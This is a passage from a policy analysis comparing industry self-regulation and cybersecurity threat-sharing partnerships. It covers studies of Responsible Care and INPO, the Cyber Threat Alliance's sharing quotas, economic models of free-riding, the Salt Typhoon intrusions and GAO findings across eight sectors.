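Unlike INPO, Responsible Care left out many firms in its industry, so researchers could compare members with non-members. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) used the Toxic Release Inventory, a federal database to which factories above a certain size must report their emissions. The data covered 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Only 130 of the firms were members in 1990 and 160 in 1996, but these firms were large and owned about a third of the facilities.

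They first weighted each chemical by its toxicity. Companies must report an accidental spill of one pound of arsenic, but only a spill of 5,000 pounds or more of isopropyl alcohol, so a pound of arsenic counted 5,000 times as much. They then calculated how much pollution a facility of a given size and type would normally produce:

relative emissions = actual emissions − predicted emissions.

If a typical paint factory with 200 workers released 100 weighted pounds a year, one that released 130 would score +30. A company improved if its facilities' scores fell from one year to the next.

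King and Lenox found no evidence that members improved faster than non-members, and in their main comparison members improved more slowly. The difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared each firm only with its own record before and after it joined or left. They advised caution about claiming that the programme did harm.

Toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half across the industry, so members could still truthfully report progress. Without the comparison group, that decline might have been credited to Responsible Care. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the general improvement mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

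The comparison has weaknesses. Members may have reported their emissions more accurately than non-members, which would make members look dirtier. Emissions tend to drop suddenly when a company installs new equipment, so the statistical models explained little of the variation from year to year. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, and King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to non-members. If so, comparing the two groups would understate the programme's effect.

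### A later estimate

As with cyber partnerships, comparing members with non-members can mislead because companies that choose to join may already differ from the rest. The bias could go in either direction, since firms might join to get help cutting pollution or to win recognition for cuts they were going to make anyway. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias using data on 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001.

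Their method relied partly on the fact that a firm joins as a whole, whereas each plant has its own pollution. In their example, pressure on Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey might make it more likely to join Responsible Care, but would not directly reduce pollution at its plant in Louisiana. Economists can therefore use conditions at a firm's other plants to predict whether it will join, then see how predicted membership relates to pollution at the plant in question. The method fails if Dow applies what it learns in New Jersey to its Louisiana plant, although they ran a statistical check designed to detect this.

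Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9 per cent compared with similar plants owned by non-members. Pollution across their sample was falling by about 4 per cent a year, so the increase equals nearly four years of average progress. The exact figure is uncertain. In an earlier draft with a smaller sample, they found no average reduction in pollution intensity, and they found an increase of 7 to 9 per cent in air pollution intensity only in some versions of the analysis. But neither draft of the paper, nor King and Lenox's study, found that members cut pollution more than non-members did.

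Responsible Care seems to have had better results with accidents than with emissions. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, used similar methods on 2,963 plants over the same years and found better safety among members. One possible reason is that an explosion immediately harms the company and makes headlines that damage the rest of the industry, while slightly higher routine emissions do neither. The program may have worked better where members already had strong reasons to act.

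### Why weak performers join

King and Lenox attribute the poor results on pollution to the lack of sanctions. When a programme gives all its members the same label, customers and neighbours find it harder to tell clean companies from dirty ones. Companies with the worst records then have the most to gain from joining, a problem economists call adverse selection. In 1990, members did pollute more than other firms of similar size in the same lines of business. They were also larger and better known, and more of their business was in chemicals, so bad publicity about the industry would have harmed them more. King and Lenox found no sign that dirty firms rushed to join later or that clean ones left.

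A separate problem, moral hazard, arises after a company joins. If the label protects it from criticism, it has less reason to spend money on reducing pollution. King reports that after Responsible Care began, an accident at one company did much less damage to other companies' share prices. The programme may thus have repaired the industry's reputation without reducing its members' emissions, and so weakened one of their reasons to improve.

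Suppose compliance costs a member k, an inspector has a probability p of detecting that it has not complied, and the resulting penalty costs it F. The member complies if

p × F > k.

If compliance costs $2 million and losing the label would cost $5 million, a company gains by complying only if the chance of detection exceeds 40 per cent. Even a severe penalty has no effect if nobody checks, and inspections achieve little if the association never expels anyone. Responsible Care lacked both outside checks and a credible penalty, while INPO inspected frequently and had several ways to penalize bad results.

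Informal pressure could in principle add to F. The oil spill commission viewed Responsible Care more favorably than the economists did, citing an analysis that credited executives of leading firms with pressing others to follow the codes. But executives can only press a company if they know about its failings, and the companies evaluated themselves.

### The move to outside certification

By late 2002, a defender of the programme could answer King and Lenox's findings by saying that a new management system had replaced its old codes and that members also had to join a security programme with third-party verification. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005.

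It is less clear whether certification solved the problem. King and Lenox's data end in 1996 and Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's in 2001, so their findings apply only to the older version of the programme. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report as saying that his research with Lenox helped Responsible Care "achieve its promise", but he is describing his own influence and gives no figures for pollution or accidents. The association also changed its management system and added the security programme at around the same time, so any improvement among members after 2005 might not be due to certification.

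A certifier can also check the wrong thing. If it confirms only that a company has a written plan for reducing waste, the company can pass without reducing any waste. Certification should help more when the standard requires results and companies that fail lose something they value.

### Which differences matter

The two programmes differed in almost every respect that might explain their results.

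| | INPO | Responsible Care before certification |
|---|---|---|
| Firms | 26 utilities in 2010, all of them members | 130 to 160 members among about 1,500 firms |
| Shared fate | One meltdown could threaten the whole industry | Accidents damaged other firms, but routine pollution did so less visibly |
| Ability to observe each other | Inspections every two years, with grades shown to all chief executives | Companies' own annual reports |
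| Sanctions | Embarrassment, higher premiums and referral to the NRC | Expulsion, which the association did not use |
| Regulatory backstop | The NRC could shut a plant | Pollution laws applied, but no agency enforced the codes |

Regulation also limited competition between nuclear utilities, while chemical companies competed for customers. We can't tell how much each difference mattered from two cases that differ in five ways. INPO had the advantage of a small group, but its history suggests that sanctions and the regulator mattered more. The number of utilities hardly changed when Peach Bottom shut down, yet INPO became much more powerful.

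Electric utilities behaved differently when the regulator was absent. According to the oil spill commission, utilities opposed rules on toxic coal ash and relied on a voluntary plan to manage it, and EPA stepped back from regulation. In 2008 a dam holding coal ash failed in Tennessee and released more than a billion gallons of it. The accident shows that organising themselves was not enough for utilities to avoid disaster, although one accident does not prove that the plan made no difference.

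The programmes also offer some evidence on whether mature trade associations help. Chemical companies put their existing association in charge of Responsible Care, while nuclear utilities created a new body just for safety. An established association can probably spread advice well but may be a poor inspector, because it lobbies for its members, depends on their fees and may find it awkward to expose or expel them. People in the oil industry told the commission that safety standards from the American Petroleum Institute, which also lobbies for the industry, increasingly reflected the "lowest common denominator" that almost every company could meet. The commission concluded that an oil safety institute would have to be separate from the American Petroleum Institute.

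The commission did not think oil companies could simply copy INPO. Nuclear plants stay in one place and use a few known designs, while oil companies work in changing locations with technology they want to keep from competitors. An inspector borrowed from a rival might learn commercial secrets. Where rivalry is strong, inspectors who work for no competitor may therefore be safer than peers, though they would need enough expertise to understand what they saw. INPO addressed this need by matching industry salaries, which government agencies often cannot do.

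### From safety to security

None of these studies tests whether an arrangement that improves safety would also stop attackers. A type of valve will tend to fail in the same way even after engineers understand the fault, so a lesson from one reactor can protect similar reactors for years. But an attacker who finds that companies are blocking one network address can move to another within hours, so an inspection every two years is far too slow a way to share warnings about such addresses.

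Basic protections change more slowly. Inspectors could check whether a company closes former employees' accounts, keeps its office network apart from its control systems and can recover from the loss of important computers. The water utilities that left default passwords in place could have fixed the problem without anticipating a sophisticated attack. Evidence from safety programmes probably applies best to this routine work, where the main difficulty is getting companies to pay for it and do it consistently.

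Secrecy also matters more in security. INPO removes a plant's name before posting inspection lessons to its members' portal, and it shares its grades only with site managers, chief executives and the insurer. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Lessons Learned from "Lessons Learned"* says INPO balances openness and privacy well, because frank criticism of designs and operations needs a private setting. EPA's worry about having to release water utilities' risk assessments suggests that a security programme would have even more reason to keep grades private.

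However, secrecy also makes it harder for outsiders to see when a programme is failing. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care only because the law required companies to publish their emissions, and they concluded that effective self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". A security programme could give a regulator or independent auditor confidential access to each company's results and publish only totals. Either would still have to judge defences that no attacker had yet tested, whereas safety inspectors can learn from frequent breakdowns and near misses.

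Shared fate may be weaker in security as well. After a meltdown or a chemical leak, the public blames the operator and often the whole industry. After a cyberattack, a company can present itself as the victim of a foreign government or a criminal gang, and its competitors can say they were better protected. Companies would then have less reason to pay to inspect one another, unless an attack on one of them would lead the government to regulate them all.

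## Threat sharing among competing cybersecurity companies

Security companies can win customers when a rival fails, and they used to treat what they knew about attackers as part of their product. The Cyber Threat Alliance (CTA) persuaded some of them to share that knowledge. Its members compete directly, and no agency supervises them the way bank examiners supervise banks, so the alliance has had to rely on its own rules to make them contribute.

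### From a handshake to bylaws

Palo Alto Networks, Fortinet, McAfee and Symantec started the alliance in 2014. Unit 42's *Happy 9th Anniversary, CTA*, by a Palo Alto Networks manager who helped set up the alliance, says the four rivals began with a handshake agreement and then worked out bylaws and a legal structure. In February 2017 they made it a formal organisation, and Cisco and Check Point joined them as founders. Michael Daniel, previously President Obama's cybersecurity coordinator, became its president.

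According to Palo Alto Networks' *We Can't Do It Alone* (2023), cybersecurity companies once stood out partly by detecting threats that others didn't. Daniel (2025), in *How Threat Sharing Hones Your Competitive Edge*, argues that the advantage now comes mainly from how a company analyses and acts on data. He has an alliance to promote, but his argument is consistent with what its members exchange. They send each other malicious files, hostile addresses and background on the attackers, and can keep their methods of analysis private.

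Sharing is also less embarrassing for the alliance's members than it was for the banks that once shared little through FS-ISAC. A bank that reports an intrusion admits that its own defences failed, whereas a security company mostly reports attacks on other people's networks. The alliance is therefore a good test of whether rivals will cooperate, but not of whether companies will admit their own failures.

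### What members must contribute

The alliance is open to companies that produce and use threat intelligence, including providers of network security, cloud services and telecommunications. According to the ISAO Standards Organization, every member must be able to connect to the alliance's platform and must meet a minimum sharing requirement. Daniel said in SC Media's *Cyber Threat Alliance CEO and former White House cyber czar* that the alliance had never had to reject an applicant for failing to meet its entry criteria.

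Members that pay the alliance more gain influence but must still share threat intelligence. *How threat intelligence is shared between vendors*, a forum post that quotes the alliance's membership page, says fees depend on a company's global revenue. Affiliate members pay more than contributing members and, unlike them, can stand for the board.

Daniel explained the original quota in Computerworld Australia's *Cyber Threat Alliance says it's good to share* (2017). Each member had to earn at least 10,000 points a day. An algorithm awarded 5 points for an observable, such as a malicious file or network address, that the alliance had not seen before. Each piece of context, such as the group behind the attack or the industry it targeted, earned another 10. A company that sent observables without context needed 2,000 new ones a day. If it added two pieces of context to each, it needed only 400,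 worth 25 points apiece.

This scoring discourages members from copying one another's reports and rewards them for explaining what they send. But it measures usefulness only roughly, since an address that an attacker abandons within an hour could score as high as one that stays in use for months. Daniel said the alliance would refine the algorithm as it learned what members valued. The quota later became weekly, and SOCRadar, an affiliate member, says it must also leave personal data out of what it shares.

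Daniel told SC Media that the CTA could in theory expel a freeloader but had never had to. The chemical industry's association also never expelled a company for ignoring its codes, but it relied on companies to report their own compliance. The CTA grades what members submit, so it would almost certainly notice if a member submitted too little. An expelled company would lose data that its rivals could still use in their products. The threat of expulsion may therefore be enough to keep members contributing, although the alliance may instead tolerate weak contributors.

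By contrast, FS-ISAC sets no such quota.

### How much members share

The Cyber Threat Alliance grew from 12 members in 2017 to 36 members from 11 countries by September 2022. It reported that members had shared 280 million observables in total and were sharing 350,000 to 400,000 a day (Cyber Threat Alliance, 2022). These are the alliance's own figures and measure only activity.

The average member was contributing about 10,000 observables a day, five times the 2017 minimum even for a company that added no context, which suggests that the quota is not the main reason for most of the sharing. The alliance may have raised the minimum since then, and the average probably hides large differences. Brown (2026), in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*, says that his company, Trinity Cyber, contributes several thousand indicators a week. If other small members do the same,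 a few large ones must supply most of the data, as we would expect from Olson's argument about uneven groups.

### Sharing research before publication

Members also show each other research before they publish it. According to the alliance's account on the website of the Internet Security Alliance, an industry group, members usually circulate a draft blog post or paper 24 to 72 hours in advance. The others can use that time to update their products, so that customers are protected before the public, including other attackers, reads about the attack technique.

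A company that receives another member's draft hours before publication could publish first and take the credit. Members trust one another not to do this, and the alliance says they more often add to each other's findings. It attributes this trust to analysts knowing each other personally, and says the programme grew as the trust did. The quota could not have produced this trust, because counting submissions does not show whether a member will keep a draft confidential until it is published. Members had shared more than 215 drafts when the alliance wrote that account, and 675 by September 2022.

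Brown says the drafts help his analysts because they explain how an attack works, while a list of addresses only shows them where to look. Neither he nor the alliance says how many attacks the advance notice stopped.

### Evidence of faster protection

The alliance's best example is WannaCry, ransomware that spread around the world in May 2017. Security companies assumed that it arrived by email and searched for the messages. When the alliance's members shared their findings, they learned that none of them had seen such an email. WannaCry was spreading through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had recently fixed.

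A company that finds no emails spreading WannaCry may have missed them. Suppose that WannaCry had been spreading by email, and that each of 12 companies independently had an even chance of catching an example. One company would miss the emails half the time, but all 12 would miss them only once in 4,096 times. By sharing that they had found none, the companies gained strong evidence that WannaCry was not spreading by email, which none of them could have had alone.

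Daniel told SC Media that this probably cut 24 to 72 hours from the response. That would help in a fast-moving attack, but he gave no data for his estimate. He also put the membership at the time at 14, although later in 2017 he had told Computerworld Australia that it was 12. Researchers outside the alliance were working on the same problem and might have solved it just as quickly. There appears to be no independent study of whether members' customers get protection sooner than other companies' customers.

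### Flaws in a rival's product

All of this sharing concerns attackers, who are every member's enemy. Cooperating is harder when one member finds a flaw in another's firewall. The finder could warn the maker privately, but it could also publish the flaw, win attention for its researchers and offer the maker's worried customers a replacement.

The alliance has a policy on members discussing vulnerabilities in one another's tools, which Cybersecurity Law Report's *Cyber Information Sharing Leader Discusses Frenemies, AI and Key Law* described as new in 2025. Its terms do not appear to be openly available, which makes its strictness impossible to judge. Any such policy has to settle who hears about a flaw first, how long the maker has to fix it, and whether the finder's sales staff may mention it. Delaying disclosure protects the maker's reputation and keeps the flaw from attackers who don't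 yet know about it, but customers need to know at once if attackers are already using it.

The policy was new eight years after the alliance became a formal organisation, which suggests that members found it easier to agree on sharing information about attackers than about each other's mistakes.

### Why companies free-ride

Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn (2003), in *Sharing Information on Computer Systems Security*, explain why a sharing body might need a quota in the first place. In their model, each of two firms chooses how much to spend on security, x, to minimise its total expected cost:

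P × L + x,

where L is the loss from a breach and P is the probability of one. P falls as the firm spends more, and also as its partner spends and shares more. In the simplest version, if the partner spends x′ and shares a fraction θ of what it learns, the firm is as safe as if it had spent an extra θx′ itself.

Suppose two firms, A and B, would each spend $900,000 if they worked alone, and that sharing means passing on half of what a firm learns. If both share, each needs to spend only $600,000, because the other's work is worth another $300,000 to it. If A stops sharing but B continues, B has to spend $900,000 again. A still gets half the benefit of that spending, so it can cut its own to $450,000.

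| | B shares half | B shares nothing |
|---|---|---|
| A shares half | A and B each spend $600,000 | A spends $900,000, B spends $450,000 |
| A shares nothing | A spends $450,000, B spends $900,000 | A and B each spend $900,000 |

Firm A saves $150,000 by breaking the sharing agreement, and Firm B would save the same. Gordon and colleagues conclude that if firms can choose how much to share, the only stable outcome is that neither shares anything, although both would be better off sharing. Sharing itself costs nothing in this model, but a firm holds back because its partner, once helped, does less of the work that the firm could also use.

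Both firms gain if someone can enforce a level of sharing, which the CTA's quota is meant to do. Gordon and colleagues found that firms would still spend less on security than would be best for the two together. A quota for new observables may also help with this, because a company that cut its research too far would struggle to find enough of them.

### When competition makes sharing worth more

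Gordon and colleagues excluded rivalry from their calculations by assuming that a breach at one firm does not raise the other's profits. They noted that if it did, firms would have another reason to withhold information. Gal-Or and Ghose (2005), in *The Economic Incentives for Sharing Security Information*, included competition in their model and found that it can instead encourage firms to share.

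Their two firms sell similar products. Each first decides how much to invest in security, t, and what fraction of its security information to share, s. Then both set their prices. Demand for a firm's product is

q = a − bp + rp′ + D,

where p is its own price, p′ is its rival's, and r measures how readily customers switch between them. A higher r means stronger rivalry. D is the effect of security on demand:

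D = t − kt′ + dt′s′ − g.

The firm gains customers by investing in security and loses some when its rival invests (kt′). It also gains customers when its rival shares information (dt′s′), because they then trust the firm's defences more. It loses customers if information it has shared leaks (g).

When firm A shares more threat information, it loses some customers because of the risk of leaks, while firm B's product becomes more attractive. B responds by raising its price. Some of B's customers would then prefer to buy from A, so A can charge more too. The more easily customers switch, the more A gains from B's higher price.

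A simplified version with invented numbers makes the effect visible. Let b = 1 and dt = 2, hold investment fixed, and let leaks cost a firm s² in demand. If A shares 40 per cent of its information, it loses 0.16 units of demand and B gains 0.8. The change in A's price is then

(2 × −0.16 + r × 0.8) / (4 − r²).

With weak rivalry (r = 0.2), company A has to cut its price by about 0.04. With strong rivalry (r = 0.8), it can raise its price by about 0.10, and its profit rises with its price. Company A does best by sharing 10 per cent of its information when rivalry is weak and 40 per cent when it is strong.

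The firms gain partly because they compete less on price, so some of the benefit comes at their customers' expense. Gal-Or and Ghose still find that sharing leaves firms and customers better off overall, as long as the firms do not use their meetings to fix prices.

The result depends heavily on customers rewarding a firm when its rival shares. Daniel tells security chiefs to consider how well a supplier cooperates with others, but there seem to be no sales figures showing that they do. The model also implies that firms with no rivals (r = 0) would share nothing, because a firm gains only softer price competition from its own sharing. Electric utilities with local monopolies do share, so the model misses other motives, such as shared fate and a tradition of mutual aid. The model shows that rivalry need not prevent sharing, but it is not evidence that rivalry usually helps.

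### When sharing gives away trade secrets

The argument changes if the shared information lowers a rival's production costs. Gal-Or and Ghose considered security costs that grow with a firm's sales. If company A's information lowers company B's cost per unit, B has a reason to cut its price, and A must cut its price too.

In the example with strong rivalry, if sharing everything would reduce B's unit cost by 1, A would do best to share 20 per cent instead of 40 per cent. If the reduction were 2 or more, A would share nothing, however strong the rivalry. A method of detecting attacks or an AI developer's training method could be a secret that reduces a rival's costs when shared.

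Two of the model's other assumptions become doubtful. The first is that leaks do little damage when a firm shares only a little information, but a trade secret can lose most of its value in a single disclosure. The second is that firms share truthfully, but a company protecting a secret could meet its obligations with accurate but unimportant information. Gal-Or and Ghose add that the firm better able to use shared information may be less willing to share. If so, the strongest company in an industry might be the hardest to recruit.

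### What contribution rules can replace

The CTA's experience suggests that a quota can stop companies from taking shared data without contributing, which is one of a regulator's jobs. A quota probably works only if software can score the contributions and members would miss the shared data if they lost access to it. Both conditions hold for malicious files and addresses, but they hold less well for reports of how a company's own defences failed, because such reports are rare and nobody outside the company knows how many it should have made.

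A quota also does not bind companies that never join. A regulator can require a careless company to improve, but the alliance can only exclude it, which does not help that company's customers. Members' rules also cannot make the alliance open its records to outsiders, who would need them to check whether customers are safer.

Members depend on the government for legal protection too, because a contract between competitors cannot exempt them from antitrust law. Cybersecurity Law Report reported that members worried about losing the protections of the 2015 information-sharing law as it approached expiry in 2025.

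## What the comparison of sectors shows

Atkins and Lawson (2021), in *An Improvised Patchwork*, asked why security partnerships work better in some sectors than in others. They interviewed more than 40 policymakers and senior company managers, read public documents, and found that the partnerships' success varied considerably. The main predictors of success appeared to be the nature of the cyber threat to firms' operations and the regulatory pressure on firms. Other factors, including the kind of competition within an industry, also mattered.

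This list overlaps only partly with the usual four predictors. Both include regulatory pressure, but a threat to a firm's operations is not quite the same as a shared threat. A bank that cannot make payments loses its business for the day, so it has reason to care about security even if no other bank faces the same attacker. Warnings from other firms become useful to it when those firms face the same threat.

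Concentration and trade associations are not among the main predictors, although Atkins and Lawson advise governments to consider a sector's size and complexity and its long-standing relationships with government. Interviews may also understate the importance of concentration. A manager who has felt pressure from a regulator will readily mention it, but may never have considered how cooperation would differ if the industry had ten times as many firms.

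### The telecommunications counterexample

Telecommunications has the usual predictors of success, but its partnership has not succeeded. AT&T, Verizon and T-Mobile serve most American mobile customers, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) regulates them. Carriers and the government have run a joint coordinating centre since 1984, before other sectors had ISACs. Foreign spies have an obvious interest in every large carrier.

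The Chinese state group Salt Typhoon still broke into telecom networks. MITRE (2025), a non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, says the group has shown it can embed itself in core networks. The FBI and CISA said in November 2024 that the intruders had stolen customers' call records and gained access to the private communications of a limited number of people, mostly in government or politics.

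AT&T and Verizon both acknowledged that the group had targeted them. The government had earlier shared classified indicators with both companies, among others, so that they could protect their customers. That service may have been little help by then, since GAO reports that only about 15 organisations were using it in October 2022 and that CISA had stopped supplying new classified indicators during the pandemic.

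Shared information did help later. In December 2024 Anne Neuberger, a White House official, said a ninth victim had come to light after the government gave companies guidance on hunting for the intruders. This is a rare public example of shared information leading a company to an attacker, but the group had already taken a great deal from other carriers.

In January 2025 the FCC ruled that a 1994 wiretapping law already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It also proposed that carriers certify their security plans every year. In November, under new leadership, the commissioners voted two to one to withdraw both the ruling and the proposal. The majority called the ruling unlawful and ineffective, and pointed to carriers' voluntary commitments to fix flaws faster and share more information. EPA's earlier attempt to regulate water utilities also relied on reinterpreting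 an old law and lasted less than a year.

A regulated company may not be under pressure to improve its security, because an agency can control its licences for decades without setting a general standard for its cyber defences. Brenner complained in 2017 that most security standards for critical infrastructure were only advisory.

Telecommunications contradicts the usual list of predictors but fits Atkins and Lawson's findings fairly well. The phones kept working while Salt Typhoon was inside the networks, so the harm fell mainly on the people it spied on and on the government. This kind of attack posed little threat to the carriers' operations, and regulators put little pressure on them to prevent it. However, this explanation is made in hindsight, and someone who knew only the sector's characteristics in 2020 could easily have predicted success. Salt Typhoon is also a very capable attacker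 and might have defeated even a good partnership.

### Eight cases compared

The next table rates telecommunications alongside the seven sectors and programmes described earlier. The letter after each rating shows its basis: F for published figures, R for public records such as laws and rules, P for participants' accounts, and J for a judgement based on all the evidence.

| Sector or programme | Concentration | Regulatory backstop | Shared threat or fate | Trade associations | Rivalry |
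|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | Uneven (F) | Strong (R) | High (F) | Strong (R) | High (J) |
| Electricity | Moderate (F) | Strong for the high-voltage grid (R) | High (J) | Strong (R) | Low (J) |
| Water | Low (F) | Weak (R) | High, though some operators doubt it (P) | Strong (P) | Low (J) |
| Pipelines before 2021 | High in some regions (F) | Weak (R) | High (J) | Strong (R) | Unclear |
| Nuclear power after 1979 | High (F) | Strong (R) | Very high (P) | New body (R) | Low (R) |
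| Chemicals before 2005 | Uneven (F) | Weak (R) | High for accidents, low for emissions (J) | Strong (R) | High (J) |
| Security companies | Moderate (J) | None (R) | High (J) | New body (R) | High (P) |
| Telecommunications | High (J) | Weak on security (R) | High (J) | Strong (R) | High (J) |

Outcomes need a table of their own because the evidence for them varies so much.

| Sector or programme | Best evidence of outcome | How much it says about the partnership |
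|---|---|---|
| Finance | No systemic cyber event as of January 2025, but considerable gaps in cooperation | Little, because banks also spend heavily and answer to examiners |
| Electricity | No cyber attack had cut supply by December 2025 | Little, because attackers may be waiting |
| Water | Many utilities lacked basic protections | A fair amount, though it relies partly on officials' impressions |
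| Pipelines | Colonial's shutdown in 2021 | Some, but it is one company |
| Nuclear power | Average reactor run doubled from 26 to 53 days | Some, but regulation tightened over the same years |
| Chemicals | Members cut pollution no more than non-members, but had better safety | The most, because researchers compared members with non-members |
| Security companies | A faster response to WannaCry | Little, because the estimate is the alliance's own |
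| Telecommunications | Salt Typhoon reached core networks | Some, but it is one campaign |

The evidence for failures is generally firmer than the evidence for successes, because prevented attacks are hard to observe. Finance and electricity, the two sectors officials praise most, have some of the weakest evidence that partnership made them safer. They may deserve the praise, but any conclusion that depends on counting them as successes is therefore uncertain.

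### Whether each predictor is necessary or sufficient

A predictor is necessary if partnerships never succeed without it, and sufficient if they always succeed with it. A single exception refutes either claim, if that case was judged correctly. A predictor that is neither necessary nor sufficient may still make success more likely.

Having a strong trade association does not predict success. Water and chemicals had strong associations and poor results, while nuclear utilities and security companies set up new bodies instead of relying on their existing associations. Associations help distribute advice and choose representatives, but they can use the same organisation to resist a regulator, as the water associations did.

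Concentration is not enough to make a partnership succeed, as the carriers and Colonial show. Nuclear power was also concentrated before Three Mile Island, but each utility kept to itself. Concentration is probably not necessary either, because the average member of the electricity sector's mutual-aid scheme serves less than half a per cent of customers.

Concentration does seem to predict who takes part. GAO found that only 68 of more than 3,000 eligible energy companies had joined CRISP, the programme that monitors utilities' networks, by June 2022. These participants, about 2 per cent of eligible companies, serve most of the country's electricity customers. WaterISAC has a similar pattern. A partnership need not stay small, however. The Cyber Threat Alliance had 16 members in May 2018 (Daniel, *Defending Against Cyber Threats*, 2018). Four years later it had more than twice as many, and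 they were still sharing hundreds of thousands of items a day.

A regulatory backstop isn't sufficient either. Examiners supervised banks closely in the years when FS-ISAC received only about one report every six months. Whether a backstop is necessary depends on what the partnership is for. Companies can share warnings without one, as security companies do when they exchange large amounts of data.

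Getting companies to fix their own weaknesses seems harder. Banks, high-voltage utilities and nuclear plants all had a regulator that could punish them for poor security or safety. Water utilities, pipeline companies and carriers faced much less pressure, and their defences had serious gaps. The main exception is Responsible Care, whose members had a better safety record even though no agency enforced its codes. An explosion stops a plant from operating, so the threat to their own business may have given members some of the incentive a regulator would have, which would fit Atkins and Lawson's other main predictor.

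Two comparisons, each within a single industry, are also evidence that regulation matters, and differences between industries cannot explain either result. Electric utilities adopted mandatory measures against Stuxnet far more often than voluntary ones, and INPO gained its authority over nuclear operators when the regulator shut Peach Bottom. A single rating for a sector also hides differences in the rules within it. *Energy Cybersecurity Regulation Overview and Recent Developments* (2023), by the law firm GableGotwals, covers the requirements for pipelines, bulk power, nuclear plants and oil and gas exploration separately.

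Shared threat is hard to test because all eight cases have it to some degree. It isn't enough for a partnership to succeed, since thousands of water utilities could have had the same exposed device with the same weak password. Shared fate varies more. Responsible Care had better results with accidents, which damaged the whole industry's reputation, than with routine emissions. This is one of the better comparisons available because the companies and the association were the same for both problems. But an accident also hurts the company that caused it, so shared fate is hard to separate from ordinary self-interest.

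Lin and Saebeler (2023), writing for the Energy Bar Association, say that harm, including damaged reputations and overreaction by lawmakers, tends to spread through an industry. If they are right, other pipeline companies had good reason to want Colonial better protected. But those companies had no evident way to make Colonial accept an assessment, whereas INPO could inspect a careless utility and show its grade to every other utility's chief executive.

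Banks and security companies both share with competitors, so rivalry does not prevent sharing. The water sector shows that a lack of rivalry isn't enough for success, since utilities there hardly compete. Rivalry seems to affect what companies share more than whether they share. Banks exchange hostile addresses, but some large ones would not support a common laboratory that might have deprived them of an advantage. Siboni and Klein, who looked at sharing initiatives in Israel and elsewhere, also discuss competition as an obstacle, along with trust and free riding.

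### What 21 organisations told GAO

In September 2023 GAO published a review of how the government and infrastructure companies share threat information. It interviewed 14 federal agencies and seven non-federal bodies. The latter were the ISACs for electricity and for state and local governments, four sector coordinating councils, and a council representing state and local authorities. GAO asked open-ended questions and counted the obstacles that people raised. At least seven organisations mentioned each of these six:

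| Obstacle | Federal agencies (of 14) | Non-federal bodies (of 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Companies short of money or staff | 8 | 5 |
| Secrecy rules that restrict what agencies can pass on | 9 | 4 |
| Warnings that arrive late | 7 | 3 |
| Companies volunteering too little | 9 | 0 |
| Reports too vague to act on | 5 | 4 |
| Weak ties between companies and agencies | 6 | 2 |

Nine agencies complained that companies did not volunteer enough information. None of the non-federal bodies mentioned this problem, though they might have agreed if GAO had asked them directly. The agencies were more willing to describe failings on their own side, such as slow warnings and excessive secrecy. A study that interviewed only industry representatives could therefore miss one of the most common obstacles.

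The FBI did not issue a notice about attacks on election officials in October 2021 until March 2022. TSA officials said that the names of targeted companies were sometimes hidden in classified reports and were difficult to get released. TSA could not warn a company until it had the name.

GAO counted answers by organisation and did not rank the sectors. It did not interview FS-ISAC, so the review cannot show whether finance does better than water. But all 14 agencies, including the Treasury and the Department of Energy, acknowledged that at least one of the obstacles remained in their sectors. Fragmentation is a problem even in finance, which has a good reputation. Treasury officials praised their relationships with the financial sector's council and ISAC, but found it hard to develop close ties with every firm. Agriculture officials had the same difficulty with a sector that runs from family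 farms to conglomerates.

GAO also made two recommendations that show how little the government measures. It asked the Office of the National Cyber Director, which coordinates federal cyber policy, to set outcome measures for eight information-sharing initiatives. The office disagreed, although by December 2024 its officials were describing plans to add such measures. GAO also asked CISA to assess whether agencies were using the best mix of sharing methods. GAO reports that in September 2025 CISA supplied agendas and notes from monthly briefings, which do not show whether the briefings worked. At that point, CISA had only partly addressed GAO's recommendation, and the one to the Office of the National Cyber Director remained open.

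Officials can't easily decide how to measure a partnership's success without an agreed aim. The Center for Internet Security's *Defining Success and Mapping the Road Ahead for Public-Private Partnership* (2021) criticizes the government for never having clearly explained, in strategic terms, what its partnership policy was supposed to achieve. An agency that wants more companies to share information and an agency that wants fewer successful attacks could judge the same partnership very differently.

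### Money, lead agencies and personal ties

Characteristics outside the usual list might explain the results equally well. One candidate is money, since large banks are rich and utilities can often recover security costs from customers. CISA officials told GAO that it may make sense for a company with few resources to replace vulnerable equipment before it spends time sharing information. Money is not sufficient for success, because large carriers and chemical companies had plenty. It might be necessary, but the evidence for that would rest on water, the only poor sector among the eight.

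The quality of the lead agency could matter too. Atkins and Lawson think agencies build better partnerships when they have a strong historical relationship with the sector, cybersecurity expertise, and resources to help companies. The Department of Energy fits this description well, as its support for CRISP shows.

GAO identified 11 methods that agencies used to share information, from briefings to systems that detect intruders. Only the Department of Energy, the Department of Defense, CISA and the FBI used more than half of these methods. Energy and the Treasury had formal agreements with their information sharing and analysis centers (ISACs), while EPA and TSA relied on informal relationships.

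The sectors with formal agreements are the ones with better reputations, but the agreements could be a result of success, because an agency has more reason to sign one with an ISAC that has money and analysts. The number of methods an agency used matches its sector's reputation less closely. The Treasury and EPA each used fewer than half, yet officials regard finance as highly as electricity. Perhaps banks need less from their lead agency because they pay for so much themselves.

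Even a capable lead agency depends on the rest of the government. Health officials told GAO that CISA and the FBI might take weeks to tell them about an incident in their own sector. In the Atlantic Council article *Modernizing critical infrastructure protection policy*, Loomis (2023) wanted the government to use its revision of the 2013 directive to clarify which agency does what.

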